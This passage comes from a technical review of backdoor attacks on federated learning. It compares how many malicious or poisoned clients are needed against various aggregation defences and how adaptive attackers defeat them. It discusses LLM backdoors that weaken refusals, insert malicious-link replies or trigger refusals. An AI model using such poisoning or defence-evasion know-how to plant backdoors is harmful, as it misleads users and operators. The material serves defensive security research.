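A fourth task in *FedGraph*, jailbreaking, did not produce a real backdoor. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present, but LLaMA-2 answered 47 percent of them with the trigger and 44 percent without it, and Mistral answered fewer with the trigger than without it. When *FedGraph*'s defence filtered out malicious updates, LLaMA-2 almost stopped answering such requests, so the malicious clients had weakened the model's refusals in general instead of tying the change to the trigger. For this kind of output, a success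 rate measured only with the trigger would greatly overstate how well the backdoor works.

*FedGraph* also varied how evenly data was spread over the clients, using the insult task on LLaMA-2. The paper says that uneven data makes plain averaging more vulnerable, but its results show the opposite. The average success rate was 56 percent with the most uneven data and 73 percent with nearly even data. Most of the increase came from one of the five attacks, which rose from 6 to 56 percent, while the others changed much less. Uneven data seemed to help attackers in classification, but these results do not clearly show the same effect in generation.

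### Poisoned data on honest clients

Zhao and colleagues poisoned the data of honest clients and found that an attacker may not need to control any clients. They studied instruction tuning, in which a language model learns to follow requests by training on example questions and answers. They cite earlier work in which an attacker could plant poisoned examples for at most $100.

Ten clients with similar data fine-tuned Vicuna or Llama-2, each with 7 billion parameters, for 100 rounds. The attacker wanted the model to answer triggered questions with a sentence inviting the user to click a malicious link. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of clients with poisoned data and the poisoned share of each client's data. The third column is the product of the two, assuming all clients have equally many examples.

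| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |

Poisoned data did more damage when it was spread over more clients. Poisoning 2 percent of the data, spread over all ten clients, gave a higher success rate than poisoning twice as much in only four of them. When Zhao and colleagues searched for the least poisoned data that gave 60 percent success, the required share of each client's data also fell as more clients held some.

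Zhao and colleagues explain the backdoor as a signal that survives averaging. An affected client's update has one part that improves ordinary answers and another that teaches the backdoor, and the second part points in much the same direction for every affected client. They measure the strength of the combined signal as

BSNR = |b|² / |r|²

where b is the part of the averaged update that lies in the backdoor direction and r is the rest. BSNR stands for backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose that each affected client contributes a backdoor part of length 0.5 and that r has length 1. If two of ten clients are affected, b has length 0.1 and the ratio is 0.01. If four are affected, b has length 0.2 and the ratio is 0.04.

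The measured ratio grew until about half of the clients were affected, and with more affected clients it peaked in an earlier round. The growth was roughly linear, but the formula implies that doubling the number of affected clients should quadruple the ratio if each client's contribution stays the same. The measure also cannot explain the most successful case, in which all ten clients hold poisoned data, because Zhao and colleagues estimate the backdoor direction by comparing the updates of affected clients with those of clean ones, and this case has no clean clients.

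Their description of the training process suggests another reason why spreading the poison helps. Once a client's model has learned the backdoor, its poisoned examples cause almost no further change. A client with 10 percent poisoned data may reach that point quickly, so much of its poison has little effect, and the clean clients then weaken the backdoor in the global model. If every client has a little poison, they all contribute to the backdoor, and there are no clean clients to weaken it. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

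An affected client trains as prescribed, mostly on clean data, and does nothing to strengthen the backdoor, so 40 percent affected clients is not equivalent to 40 percent malicious clients. One affected client in ten had almost no effect after taking part in up to 100 rounds, while Yoo and Kwak's attacker backdoored a sentiment classifier with about two poisoned updates. The tasks and models differ, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that controlling the update helps an attacker far more than supplying a few poisoned examples. For an attacker who can only supply data, the number of poisoned examples and how widely they spread are better measures than the number of clients.

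*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to 25 honest clients, more question sets and more models. It shares several authors with the earlier paper, so it is not an independent check. In the main tests, 10 percent of every client's data was poisoned. Three of the four question sets had 5,000 training examples, so each client had 200, 20 of them poisoned. The backdoor began to appear when about 2 percent of every client's data was poisoned.

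On one of these sets, FreebaseQA, *ProtegoFed* compares nine models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The success rate showed no clear trend with size. It was 80 percent for the smallest model, 98 percent for the largest, and lowest, at 78 percent, for a model with 7 billion parameters. This is compatible with the earlier finding that wider image and text classifiers were easier to backdoor, because even the smallest of these language models is far larger than those classifiers.

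The design of the trigger made a greater difference. With the same clients and the same amount of poison, a simple inserted trigger succeeded 98 percent of the time on the question set WebQA, while a trigger whose parts had to appear in different places succeeded only 21 percent of the time, a failure by most thresholds. But on two other question sets, the multi-part trigger succeeded 97 and 99 percent of the time.

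*ProtegoFed* scores the attacker's output by exact match, which makes its results relevant to the comparison with classification too. They show that large language models can learn to reproduce a whole sentence almost every time, so output length alone cannot explain why the headline backdoor had exact-match rates of only 63 and 85 percent. But the language models had far more exposure to the poison, since all 25 clients held some of it and trained for up to 100 rounds.

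### One attacker among sixteen participants

Biswas and colleagues studied a system without a central server. Sixteen participants fine-tuned a language model with LoRA, and in each of 24 rounds every participant averaged its LoRA weights with those of three neighbours. The one malicious participant poisoned 15 or 30 percent of its training data, depending on the dataset, so that the model would refuse any request containing the trigger.

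By the end, the attacker's neighbours refused 48 to 63 percent of triggered requests on average, across two models and two datasets. In the setting that Biswas and colleagues examined most closely, the worst-affected honest participant refused 78 percent, compared with 5 percent without an attacker. Honest participants also passed the backdoor on, because they shared weights that already contained part of it.

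The attacker is one of sixteen participants, or 6 percent, but its influence on its neighbours is greater than that. Each neighbour averages four sets of weights, including the attacker's, so the attacker contributes 25 percent of the average in every round. The closest equivalent with a server would be one malicious client in a round of four. In Zhao and colleagues' test, a single affected client contributed only 10 percent, and less of its data was poisoned. The attacker here also ignored the models it received, which kept honest participants from weakening the backdoor in its own model.

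A refusal is probably an easier target than an invented sentence, because chat models can already refuse and the attacker only has to connect this behaviour to a trigger. Biswas and colleagues also used a looser standard than exact match, counting any output with a typical refusal phrase as a success. Success rates still varied widely across the three runs per setting, with a standard deviation as high as 29 percentage points. In one run, the neighbours' average was only 31 percent.

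The backdoor also took time to appear. For the first ten rounds or so, the neighbours' refusal rate was about the same as without an attacker, and then it climbed to around 50 percent. In a ten-round experiment, one attacker among sixteen would have seemed too few. Other experiments on generation were also short, including Yoo and Kwak's headline training, which lasted 20 rounds, and *FedGraph*'s fine-tuning, which lasted 20 rounds according to its main text and 10 according to its appendix. If an attack with few malicious clients fails in such a short run, it may have needed more rounds.

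## How the server's aggregation rule changes the number

Most of the thresholds so far come from servers that simply average every update they receive. A server can also scale down large updates, take a median, discard outliers or repair the model afterwards. The best of these defences raise the required share of malicious clients to 40 percent or more when the attack isn't adapted to them, but most of them fail with one or two malicious clients in 20 when the attacker knows the defence and sees every honest update.

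### Norm clipping and added noise

With norm clipping, the server shrinks any update longer than a bound M to exactly that length:

clipped Δ = Δ / max(1, |Δ| / M)

The three clients from before have 100, 100 and 200 examples and send updates of +4.00, +0.02 and −0.04. Plain averaging moves the parameter by +0.985. With a bound of 0.10, the server shrinks the first update to +0.10, and the weighted mean is (10 + 2 − 8) / 400 = +0.01. In a model with many parameters, the server multiplies every entry of the update by the same factor, so a poisoned update becomes shorter but keeps its direction. For example, a bound of 2.5 turns the update (3, 4), which has length 5, into (1.5, 2).

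Sun and colleagues tested clipping on handwritten digits with one malicious client among the 30 in every round, a malicious share of 3.3 percent. The attacker knew the bound on update length and stayed within it. In most rounds, at least 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on the ordinary task, but a bound of 5 did not. Because the server averaged 30 updates, these bounds let the attacker move the model by at most 0.1 and 0.17 per round.

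Clipping to a bound of 3 therefore raised the required share above 3.3 percent in this system, though perhaps not by much. How far an attacker can push the model grows with both its share of the clients and the bound, so 5.5 percent of the clients under a bound of 3 could push the model as far as 3.3 percent under a bound of 5, where the attack still worked. Sun and colleagues also point out that a better attack may exist within the same bound, especially if the attacker can plan over several rounds.

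Sun and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to the model after clipping with a bound of 5 weakened the attack that had survived clipping alone. However, how much noise a model can tolerate depends on the task. *FedGraph* tested noise on LLaMA-2 with up to four malicious clients among ten. Noise at a level normally used to protect privacy reduced the success rates of all five backdoors to zero, but the model then wrote gibberish. A milder form left success rates of 47 to 87 percent.

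Clipping did little against Yoo and Kwak's rare-word backdoor. For sorting messages into topics, the tightest bound they found that did not harm the ordinary task was 0.5. At that bound, the backdoor was somewhat weaker during training but ended at nearly the same success rate as without clipping. Adding noise did even less, leaving a success rate of about 75 percent even when there was enough noise to interfere noticeably with the ordinary task.

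Clipping had less effect on this attack than on ordinary data poisoning because this attacker needs to change very few numbers. Three trigger words in DistilBERT have 3 × 768 = 2,304 embedding values, out of about 66 million parameters. Changing each value by 0.01 gives an update of length 0.01 × √2,304 = 0.48, which is within the bound. Changing all 66 million parameters by 0.01 gives a length of about 81. Clipping still had some effect because the malicious client's ordinary training adds to the length of its update. The same bound made ordinary data poisoning, which changes the whole model, much less effective.

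Small poisoned updates can also accumulate here, because honest clients don't push the trigger's embedding back as they could with Sun and colleagues' sevens.

### The coordinate-wise median

With the coordinate-wise median, the server handles each parameter separately. It sorts the values the clients sent and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two if the number of clients is even.

Suppose ten clients each send a change to one number in a trigger word's embedding. Nine are honest and send 0 because the word doesn't appear in their data, while the malicious one sends +0.80. The mean is +0.08, but the median is 0. The median stays at 0 if two, three or four of the ten clients are malicious. With five, it jumps to +0.40, halfway between the two middle values.

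Averaging only dilutes the poisoned value with the honest clients' zeros, so the model parameter still changes, whereas the median leaves it unchanged as long as more than half of the clients send zero.

In Yoo and Kwak's tests, median aggregation prevented the backdoor when a small share of clients was malicious, but the backdoor's success rate rose noticeably when the share was 20 percent. They consider a share that high infeasible in normal circumstances.

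Random sampling probably explains why 20 percent of all clients made a difference, even though the attacker in the example needs half of the clients in a round. With 20 malicious clients among 100, about one in 40 ten-client rounds has at least five malicious clients. One such round can do a lot of damage, because the median then passes on half or more of the poisoned change instead of a tenth, and the server momentum in this test could multiply it by up to ten. When 10 percent of all clients are malicious, such rounds almost never occur.

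The median protects less well where honest updates disagree. Suppose eight honest clients send −0.35, −0.25, −0.15, −0.05, +0.05, +0.15, +0.25 and +0.35 for some other parameter, so their median is 0. If two malicious clients send +5, the middle two values become +0.05 and +0.15, and the median moves to +0.10. Sending +500 would have the same effect. The attacker can shift each parameter only within the range of honest values, but can do this to millions of parameters at once.

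Fenaux and colleagues found that such small shifts add up to a working backdoor. They tested median-of-means, in which the server divides the updates into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. This rule withstood one malicious client among 20 but not two. Repeating it ten times with different groups and averaging the results made no meaningful difference.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, also did poorly on language models. In *FedGraph*'s insult task, five backdoors on LLaMA-2 had an average success rate of 63 percent when the server used this rule, compared with 68 percent under plain averaging. Up to 40 percent of clients were malicious and honest clients held different kinds of text, so the geometric median could still be close to the malicious updates.

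### Krum and Multi-Krum

Krum adopts the update closest to its neighbours, while Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Yoo and Kwak found that Multi-Krum stopped the rare-word backdoor when fewer than 10 percent of clients were malicious, although clean accuracy also fell. This 10 percent limit is lower than the median's but well above the 1 percent or less that their attack needed under averaging.

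Selecting updates can give a malicious client more weight than averaging would, a drawback that clipping and the median do not share. Under averaging, one client in 20 has a weight of 5 percent. If Krum selects that client's update, its weight in the round is 100 percent, so other updates no longer dilute the attack. Fenaux and colleagues broke Krum with only one malicious client among 20, with a success rate of 97 percent.

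Multi-Krum can also increase the share of malicious updates in the average if it discards honest updates and keeps malicious ones. *FAROS* tested it on CIFAR-10 images against two attacks that manipulate updates, and its effect depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of an attack that replaces the whole model from 65 to 3 percent. When the attack kept poisoned updates close to the global model, the success rate rose from 14 percent under plain averaging to 27 percent according to the paper's table, or 47 percent according to its text. The paper does not state the share of malicious clients, so these results cannot be used to estimate a threshold.

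### Clustering and outlier detection

Many newer defences look for groups of similar updates and discard the rest. FLAME, a common baseline, keeps the largest group of updates that point in similar directions, clips them to the median length and adds noise. Multi-Metrics measures the distance between updates in three ways, combines the results into a score for each update and keeps the 30 percent with the lowest scores.

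Abacha and colleagues compared several such defences on CIFAR-10 with four malicious clients among 20, all taking part in every round. The clients' data were uneven. The table shows backdoor success rates for three attacks, none of which adapts to the defence.

| Defence | Every malicious client uses the full trigger | Each uses a part of the trigger | Backdoor in rarely changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
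| None | 99.8% | 46.4% | 99.5% |
| FLAME | 1.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| FoolsGold | 70.4% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| FedGrad | 0.9% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| AlignIns | 87.8% | 1.0% | 93.2% |
| FedSurrogate | 1.6% | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Having 20 percent malicious clients was thus far too few or more than enough, depending on the combination of attack and defence. The similarity of the clients' data mattered just as much. When all clients had similar data, AlignIns held all three attacks below 0.3 percent. With uneven data, honest updates also point in unusual directions, which makes malicious ones harder to identify.

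FedSurrogate, Abacha and colleagues' own defence, focuses on the five layers where clients' updates differ most. It groups clients by their updates to those layers and uses each client's record over many rounds to correct mistakes. If it still flags a client, it replaces that client's suspicious layers with those of a similar trusted client.

Abacha and colleagues also varied the malicious share from 10 to 45 percent. The success rate stayed below 1.6 percent up to a share of 35 percent, then rose to 15 percent at 40 and 75 percent at 45. The defence trusts the largest group only if it contains at least 11 of the 20 clients. At 45 percent there are exactly 11 honest clients, so misplacing one of them is enough to leave their group too small to be trusted, which may explain the sudden failure.

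These defences rely on different assumptions about what a malicious update looks like. FLAME and FedSurrogate treat the largest group as honest and look for malicious updates outside it. *FedGraph* is based on the observation that malicious clients share a goal, so their updates resemble one another more than honest updates do. Its server links clients whose updates are very similar and judges each client by its position in the resulting network.

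On *FedGraph*'s insult task with LLaMA-2, this method removed 92 to 100 percent of malicious updates, depending on the attack, and reduced the attack success rate to zero. FLAME removed on average 19 percent of malicious updates and 50 percent of honest ones. With four malicious clients among ten, that leaves about 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest updates per round, which raises the malicious share from 40 to about 52 percent. The average attack success rate was 74 percent with FLAME, compared with 68 percent under plain averaging.

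Looking for agreement among malicious clients makes most sense in a small system where several take part in every round, because a lone malicious client produces no agreement to find. If 1 percent of a large population is malicious and the server picks ten clients at random, it picks at least two malicious clients in only about one round in 230. *FedGraph*'s good results with up to four malicious clients in ten therefore do not imply that it would stop an attack in which 1 percent of clients are malicious.

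The server can also test each client's model on clean data and reject those that perform badly. This did not work against the rare-word backdoor, because Yoo and Kwak's poisoned models were as accurate on clean text as those from honest clients.

### Repairing the model after aggregation

The server can also accept updates without filtering them and then try to remove the backdoor from the resulting model. The simplest method is fine-tuning on clean data. Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on 2,000 clean examples, fewer than the average client held, and limited the size of each training step to avoid destroying the model. This removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client in 20. An attacker who expected the fine-tuning and made the backdoor stronger still reached a success rate of 87 percent with one client.

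In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) propose repairing the model after training, using information about the trigger collected during training. In training, each client picks out suspicious examples in its own data and trains a small generator to imitate them. The server averages the generators along with the models. After the last round, the server uses the combined generator to create suspicious inputs and trains the model to give every label the same probability on them. It also trains the model on 500 clean examples to preserve its performance on the ordinary task.

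Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 clients, 20 of them per round, with malicious shares of 20, 30 and 40 percent. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate after the repair was about 4 percent at every share, compared with an average of 98 percent without a defence. Results on traffic signs were similar. No threshold appears in this range, but the method assumes that malicious clients, even if they poison their data, still look for suspicious examples and train the generator as prescribed. An attacker who controls a client's software could skip both steps, so the result holds only for data poisoning.

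A repair after the last round also does nothing for clients that use the model while it is still learning.

Wehbi and colleagues' results for FLAME conflict with those of Abacha and colleagues. With FLAME in place, the average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 68 percent in the first study and about 2 percent in the second. Both studies used equally uneven data and attacks that did not adapt to the defence. Wehbi and colleagues sampled clients at random and tested larger shares of malicious clients. At a 40 percent share, about a fifth of rounds would have had at least as many malicious clients as honest ones. This cannot fully explain the conflict, because they report that FLAME also failed at 20 percent, where such rounds are extremely rare. The share of malicious clients needed to defeat a defence in one simulation may therefore not apply in another.

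### What an attacker with full information needs

Fenaux and colleagues asked how few clients the strongest possible attacker would need. Their attacker knows the aggregation rule and its settings, and sees all honest updates in a round before sending its own. They designed attacks on 13 defences and ran them against seven, expecting the other six to fail in the same way.

The table gives the smallest number of malicious clients, out of 20, that broke each defence on CIFAR-10, first with the defence alone and then with fine-tuning on clean data added to repair the model. All clients had similar data. Where eight malicious clients were not enough, the table gives the success rate with eight.

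| Aggregation rule | Clients needed | Success rate | Clients needed with repair | Success rate with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1 | 99.6% | 1 | 87.5% |
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90.5% | 4 | 67.9% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | More than 8 | 26.9% |
| Median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 84.7% |
| Repeated median-of-means | 2 | 99.8% | 2 | 94.3% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | More than 8 | 13.7% |
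| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | More than 8 | 35.5% |

With 20 clients, the smallest possible malicious share is 5 percent, so the table would show the same number for a rule that fails at 5 percent and one that fails at 0.1 percent. Clipping and Krum may be better than plain averaging at lower shares, even though all three have a 1 in the second column.

The number of malicious clients needed also depended on the data and the model, except with Krum, which one client could break in every setting. With uneven data on CIFAR-10, breaking FLAME took four clients instead of two, while breaking Multi-Metrics took two instead of four. On handwritten digits, where the model was much smaller, breaking FLAME took eight. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a backdoor is harder to hide when the task is simple and the model has fewer parameters.

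To explain why single defences fail, Fenaux and colleagues classify attacks by their deviation, δ, which is the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. Robust rules and outlier detection work well against large deviations because they discard distant updates or limit their influence, but they let through small deviations, which can carry a backdoor. Repairing the model afterwards by training on clean data works well against small changes, but undoing a large one takes so much retraining that the model loses what it learned from the clients.

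Each kind of defence can therefore stop attacks that the other misses. Suppose the aggregation rule stops every attack with a deviation above δ₁ and the repair removes every backdoor with a deviation below δ₂. An attacker facing both needs a deviation between δ₂ and δ₁. If δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁, no such deviation exists. Combining two defences of the same kind adds little, because both miss the same attacks.

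Of the six combinations in the table, repair with FLAME, with Krum and with Multi-Metrics withstood eight malicious clients. These three also withstood the attack on uneven data and on handwritten digits. The combination with clipping failed at four malicious clients, and the two with median-of-means failed at two, no more than it took without the repair. The difference probably arises because FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics exclude whole updates, so an attacker's updates have to stay close to the honest ones to have any effect. Clipping and median-of-means let every client influence the result in every round, and the backdoor can grow too strong for the repair to remove.

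Here, "held" means that the attack's success rate stayed below 50 percent. Repair with Multi-Metrics left success rates of 36 to 38 percent in the three settings, far above chance, so by a stricter standard it would have failed with eight malicious clients or fewer.

Fenaux and colleagues attacked the combinations with the methods they had designed against each aggregation rule alone. They argue that the best attack on the rule must also be the best attack on the combination, because in both cases the attacker wants the largest deviation that the rule lets through. This argument assumes that a repair removes small changes of any kind more easily than large ones.

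The rare-word backdoor may be an exception. It changes few of the model's weights, so its deviation can be small, but clean text does not contain the trigger words, so fine-tuning on it would leave their embeddings almost unchanged. Yoo and Kwak cite earlier work on centrally trained language models where such backdoors survived fine-tuning. Fenaux and colleagues tested only images and left text for future work. Their results are good evidence that combining the two kinds of defence can raise the required share above 40 percent for image models, but they may not apply to language models.

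### Fixed and adaptive attackers

How well a defence works depends heavily on whether the attacker reacts to it. The clearest comparison is for FLAME, which Abacha and colleagues and Fenaux and colleagues both tested on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network, 20 clients and equally uneven data. Four malicious clients using fixed attacks had success rates of about 2 percent, but four with full information broke the defence.

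The same difference appears within Fenaux and colleagues' own tests. When eight of 20 clients used older, fixed attacks against the three best combinations, success rates were 3 to 4 percent in all but one case, which reached 22 percent. The adaptive attacks reached 14 to 36 percent against the same combinations. Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can show that it stops those attacks, but most of the reported success rates suggest broader protection.

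However, no real client has full information. A malicious phone receives the global model when the server picks it and may know the defence from a publication, but it doesn't see what the other phones in the round are about to send. Fenaux and colleagues justify their assumption by analogy with cryptography, where designers want a system to withstand a stronger opponent than it is likely to meet. Their attacker is therefore a good test for a defence, but one or two clients in 20 is not a realistic estimate of what an ordinary attacker needs.

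Attackers between these extremes have had mixed results. Abacha and colleagues designed two attacks in which malicious clients use their knowledge of FedSurrogate to disguise their updates, without seeing honest clients' updates. With 20 percent of clients malicious, neither attack exceeded a 2.6 percent success rate on CIFAR-10. But two failed attacks are limited evidence, and a defence's designers have little reason to look for one that succeeds. Yoo and Kwak's attacker planted a backdoor despite clipping, although it saw only its own data and the global models it received.

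How much an attacker gains from seeing honest updates probably depends on the rule. A clipping bound is a fixed number, and an attacker who knows it gains little from seeing what others send. Krum and the clustering defences compare each update with the others in the round, so an attacker who can't see those has to guess which updates will be accepted. Under these rules, a real attacker could need many more clients than Fenaux and colleagues report.

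The recent tests of defences also provide little evidence about low malicious shares. Abacha and colleagues started at 10 percent and Wehbi and colleagues at 20 percent, while *FedGraph* concentrated on shares of up to 40 percent. Low shares can be hard to defend against even though the attacker sends fewer poisoned updates. A single malicious client in a round forms no group for a clustering rule to detect, and the server can collect less evidence about a client that takes part only once. Yoo and Kwak tested defences with about 1 percent of clients malicious and found that clipping failed while the median and Multi-Krum worked.

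### Secure aggregation

Most of these rules require the server to see each client's update. Many federated systems try to prevent this, because an update can reveal something about the data it was computed from. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates in a round.

Clients hide their updates by adding random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose one client's update is 0.10 and another's is 0.02, and the two secretly agree on the random number 7.31. The first client adds it and sends 7.41, while the second subtracts it and sends −7.29. The server learns nothing about either update from one of these numbers alone, but their sum is 0.12, the same as for the original updates. Real protocols do this for every pair of clients and every parameter, and can handle clients that drop out.

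A server that receives only sums of client updates can still average them, add noise to the result and repair the finished model, but it would need much more elaborate cryptography to take a coordinate-wise median, compute Krum scores or look for clusters. Median-of-means could be adapted because it needs only the average of each group, but smaller groups hide each client's update less well.

Clipping can work with secure aggregation, but the clients have to do it themselves because the server can't shrink an update it can't see. A malicious client could skip that step. A range proof solves this problem by proving cryptographically that a hidden value lies within given limits, in this case that the update's length is within the clipping bound. In 2019, Sun and colleagues described efficient range proofs for this purpose as an open research problem. Fenaux and colleagues now consider clipping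 efficient enough to implement with such proofs, and therefore a good match for secure aggregation.

Secure aggregation therefore rules out the most effective defences in Fenaux and colleagues' tests, because all three combinations that withstood eight malicious clients in 20 compare individual updates. The best remaining option, clipping with repair, failed against four. Wehbi and colleagues' repair would also work with secure aggregation in principle, since the server needs only the average of the clients' models and the average of their generators. But hiding the individual generators would make it even harder to notice a malicious client that sends a useless one.

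## The clean-accuracy constraint on attacker and defender

A server can remove any backdoor if accuracy doesn't matter. Fenaux and colleagues give the extreme example of resetting all the model's weights to random values, which destroys the backdoor and everything else the model has learned. No operator would use a defence that ruins the model. The attacker also has to preserve accuracy, because an operator who sees it fall on ordinary inputs is unlikely to release the model, and a backdoor in an unreleased model is useless. The number of malicious clients an attack needs therefore depends on how much clean accuracy each side can tolerate losing.

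### How the constraint limits the attacker

A malicious client has two goals, which Fenaux and colleagues combine into one quantity to minimise:

error on ordinary inputs + error on triggered inputs

When the main task and the backdoor depend on the same weights, reducing the error on one can increase the error on the other. A large update might plant the backdoor in one round, but it would also reduce accuracy on clean inputs, so the attacker has to send smaller updates. The effect resembles norm clipping, except that the attacker chooses the bound. If the attacker has to halve the norm of each update to stay unnoticed, they need about twice as many poisoned updates. In a fixed number of training rounds, that requires about twice the share of malicious clients.

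Yoo and Kwak's rare-word attack largely avoids this conflict. In all five of their main settings, clean accuracy was virtually identical to that of a model trained without an attacker, with no statistically significant differences. Changing all word embeddings lowered clean accuracy considerably, and training failed to converge on either task with scaled model replacement. All three attacks used 1 percent of the clients, so the outcome depended on which weights the attackers changed and how.

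The rare-word attack separates the backdoor from the main task almost completely, because it changes only the embeddings of words that never appear in ordinary texts. The attacker can therefore make the backdoor as strong as the server's rule allows without reducing clean accuracy, which helps explain why two or three poisoned updates were enough.

An attacker still can't neglect the ordinary task. Wang and colleagues found that malicious clients planted a weaker backdoor when they trained only on backdoor images than when they mixed in ordinary ones.

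### Why a validation check misses the backdoor

In a validation check, the server tests each client's model on clean data and rejects any that do badly. This assumes that poisoning harms the ordinary task. The assumption fails against the rare-word attack, because the clean data don't contain the trigger words and the poisoned model scores exactly as an honest one would. A larger validation set wouldn't help unless it included the trigger.

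Attacks that lower clean accuracy somewhat can also go unnoticed. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) tested an undefended server with one malicious client in every round. On handwritten digits, the backdoor success rate reached 88 percent while clean accuracy fell from 94 to 92 percent. On CIFAR-10, it reached about 90 percent while clean accuracy fell from 88 to 84 percent. With 500 test examples, an accuracy of 94 percent has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so an operator could easily mistake the two-point drop on digits for chance.

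Naseri and colleagues then raised the number of malicious clients to 90 out of 100. Clean accuracy was still about 88 percent on the digits and 78 percent on CIFAR-10, and they concluded that looking for a drop in accuracy is not a workable way to detect backdoors. The drop was larger on tweets, from about 80 to 70 percent when a fifth of the clients were malicious. An operator might notice that drop, but only if they knew what accuracy to expect. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that real applications often have no reliable benchmark, so the operator may assume the reduced accuracy is the best achievable.

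### What robust rules cost the defender

Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attacker. Dao and colleagues made a similar comparison with 100 clients, apparently on the same dataset, and separately measured backdoor success on CIFAR-10 when 10 percent of clients were malicious. The table combines their results. Trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest.

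| Aggregation rule | Clean accuracy, 1,000 clients | Clean accuracy, 100 clients | Backdoor success, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 74.8% | 58.2% |
| Norm clipping | 86.6% | 73.3% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | 72.5% | 12.2% |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | 68.9% | 81.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 84.2% | 54.1% | 59.5% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 68.2% | 5.1% |

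In the larger system, Multi-Krum reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 points, the coordinate-wise median by 2.4 and Krum by almost 40. In the smaller one, Krum reduced it by only 6.6 points and the median by more than 20. Krum probably improved in large part because each client had more data. It uses one client's update per round, and that client had about 50 images in the larger system but up to 500 in the smaller one. The median may have done worse because the smaller system had more uneven data and only 10 clients per round instead of 25.

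A defense that greatly reduces accuracy may still fail to stop the backdoor. In the smaller system, using the median reduced the model's accuracy by more than a quarter and left the backdoor as successful as under plain averaging.

A defence can also look good because the tests don't show how much clean accuracy it loses. RobustLR, which reverses the direction of some parameter changes when clients disagree, held the mean backdoor success rate to 11.3 percent in Dao and colleagues' tests. But a model trained from scratch with RobustLR had a clean accuracy of just 27.9 percent. The backdoor tests didn't show this because they started from a model already trained with plain averaging.

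Certified defences also reduced clean accuracy. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison, the ensemble method reached 74.2 percent and CRFL 64.1 percent, which were 12 and 22 points below plain averaging.

### Two different prices for Multi-Krum

Yoo and Kwak report that Multi-Krum lowered clean accuracy by about 7 points even when it rejected few updates, far more than the 0.4 points in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison. The difference is more likely due to the size of the rounds and the length of training than to the attack, since the rare-word backdoor doesn't lower clean accuracy.

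In Shejwalkar and colleagues' version, Multi-Krum keeps c of the m updates in a round, where f is the number of malicious ones and

m − c > 2f + 2

With 25 clients per round and no malicious ones, the server keeps up to 22 updates and discards 12 percent. With 10 clients per round, as in Yoo and Kwak's system, the same formula would keep 7 and discard 30 percent. If one client in the round is malicious, the server keeps 20 of 25 updates but only 5 of 10. Yoo and Kwak may have used a different cutoff, but small rounds generally leave less room for discarding updates.

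Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 1,000 rounds, and the average client took part in 25 of them, so the model could still learn from a client later if the server discarded its update in one round. Yoo and Kwak's topic classifier normally trained for 50 rounds, and the average client took part in five. The tasks and models differed too, and neither group tested which difference mattered most.

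In Dao and colleagues' experiments, the server knew how many malicious updates each round contained and discarded exactly that many. Without an attack it discarded nothing, so this version of Multi-Krum should have matched plain averaging. It scored 2.3 points lower, which suggests that gaps this small can arise by chance or from details of the training.

### Tighter clipping and more noise

An operator who uses clipping and added noise can choose how much accuracy to give up. Yoo and Kwak found that clipping below a bound of 0.5 weakened the rare-word backdoor further but also lowered clean accuracy. Fenaux and colleagues write that a clipping bound small enough to stop their attack would greatly reduce accuracy.

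Naseri and colleagues measured the trade-off with one malicious client in every round. Their strongest defence clipped updates and then added enough noise to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model reveals little about whether any one client took part.

| Defence | Digits: backdoor success | Digits: clean accuracy | Tweets: backdoor success | Tweets: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
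| None | 88% | 92% | 95% | 80% |
| Clipping | 37% | 90% | 43% | 80% |
| Clipping with a tighter bound | 7% | 90% | – | – |
| Clipping with noise for privacy | 6% | 78% | 15% | 55% |

Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy protects against backdoors better than clipping does. On the digits, this depends on the clipping bound. The tighter bound was almost as effective as differential privacy, with clean accuracy 12 points higher. On the tweets, noise reduced the backdoor's success much further, but clean accuracy was 55 percent, barely better than guessing between two labels.

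Accuracy on a next-word task fell from about 20 to 16 percent, a loss of a fifth of the model's correct predictions, though the paper describes the loss as very small. The backdoors still succeeded 39 to 50 percent of the time.

Clients can also add the noise themselves, but a malicious client may skip this step. When only honest clients added noise, the backdoor was more successful than with no defence. With 30 malicious clients out of 100, clean accuracy on the digits also fell from about 96 to 76 percent. The noise weakened the honest clients' contribution to the model but not the attacker's.

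### Honest clients with unusual data

Average accuracy can hide a loss for a few people. If a group supplies 1 percent of the test data and its accuracy drops from 90 to 50 percent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, the same drop that Multi-Krum causes in the larger system.

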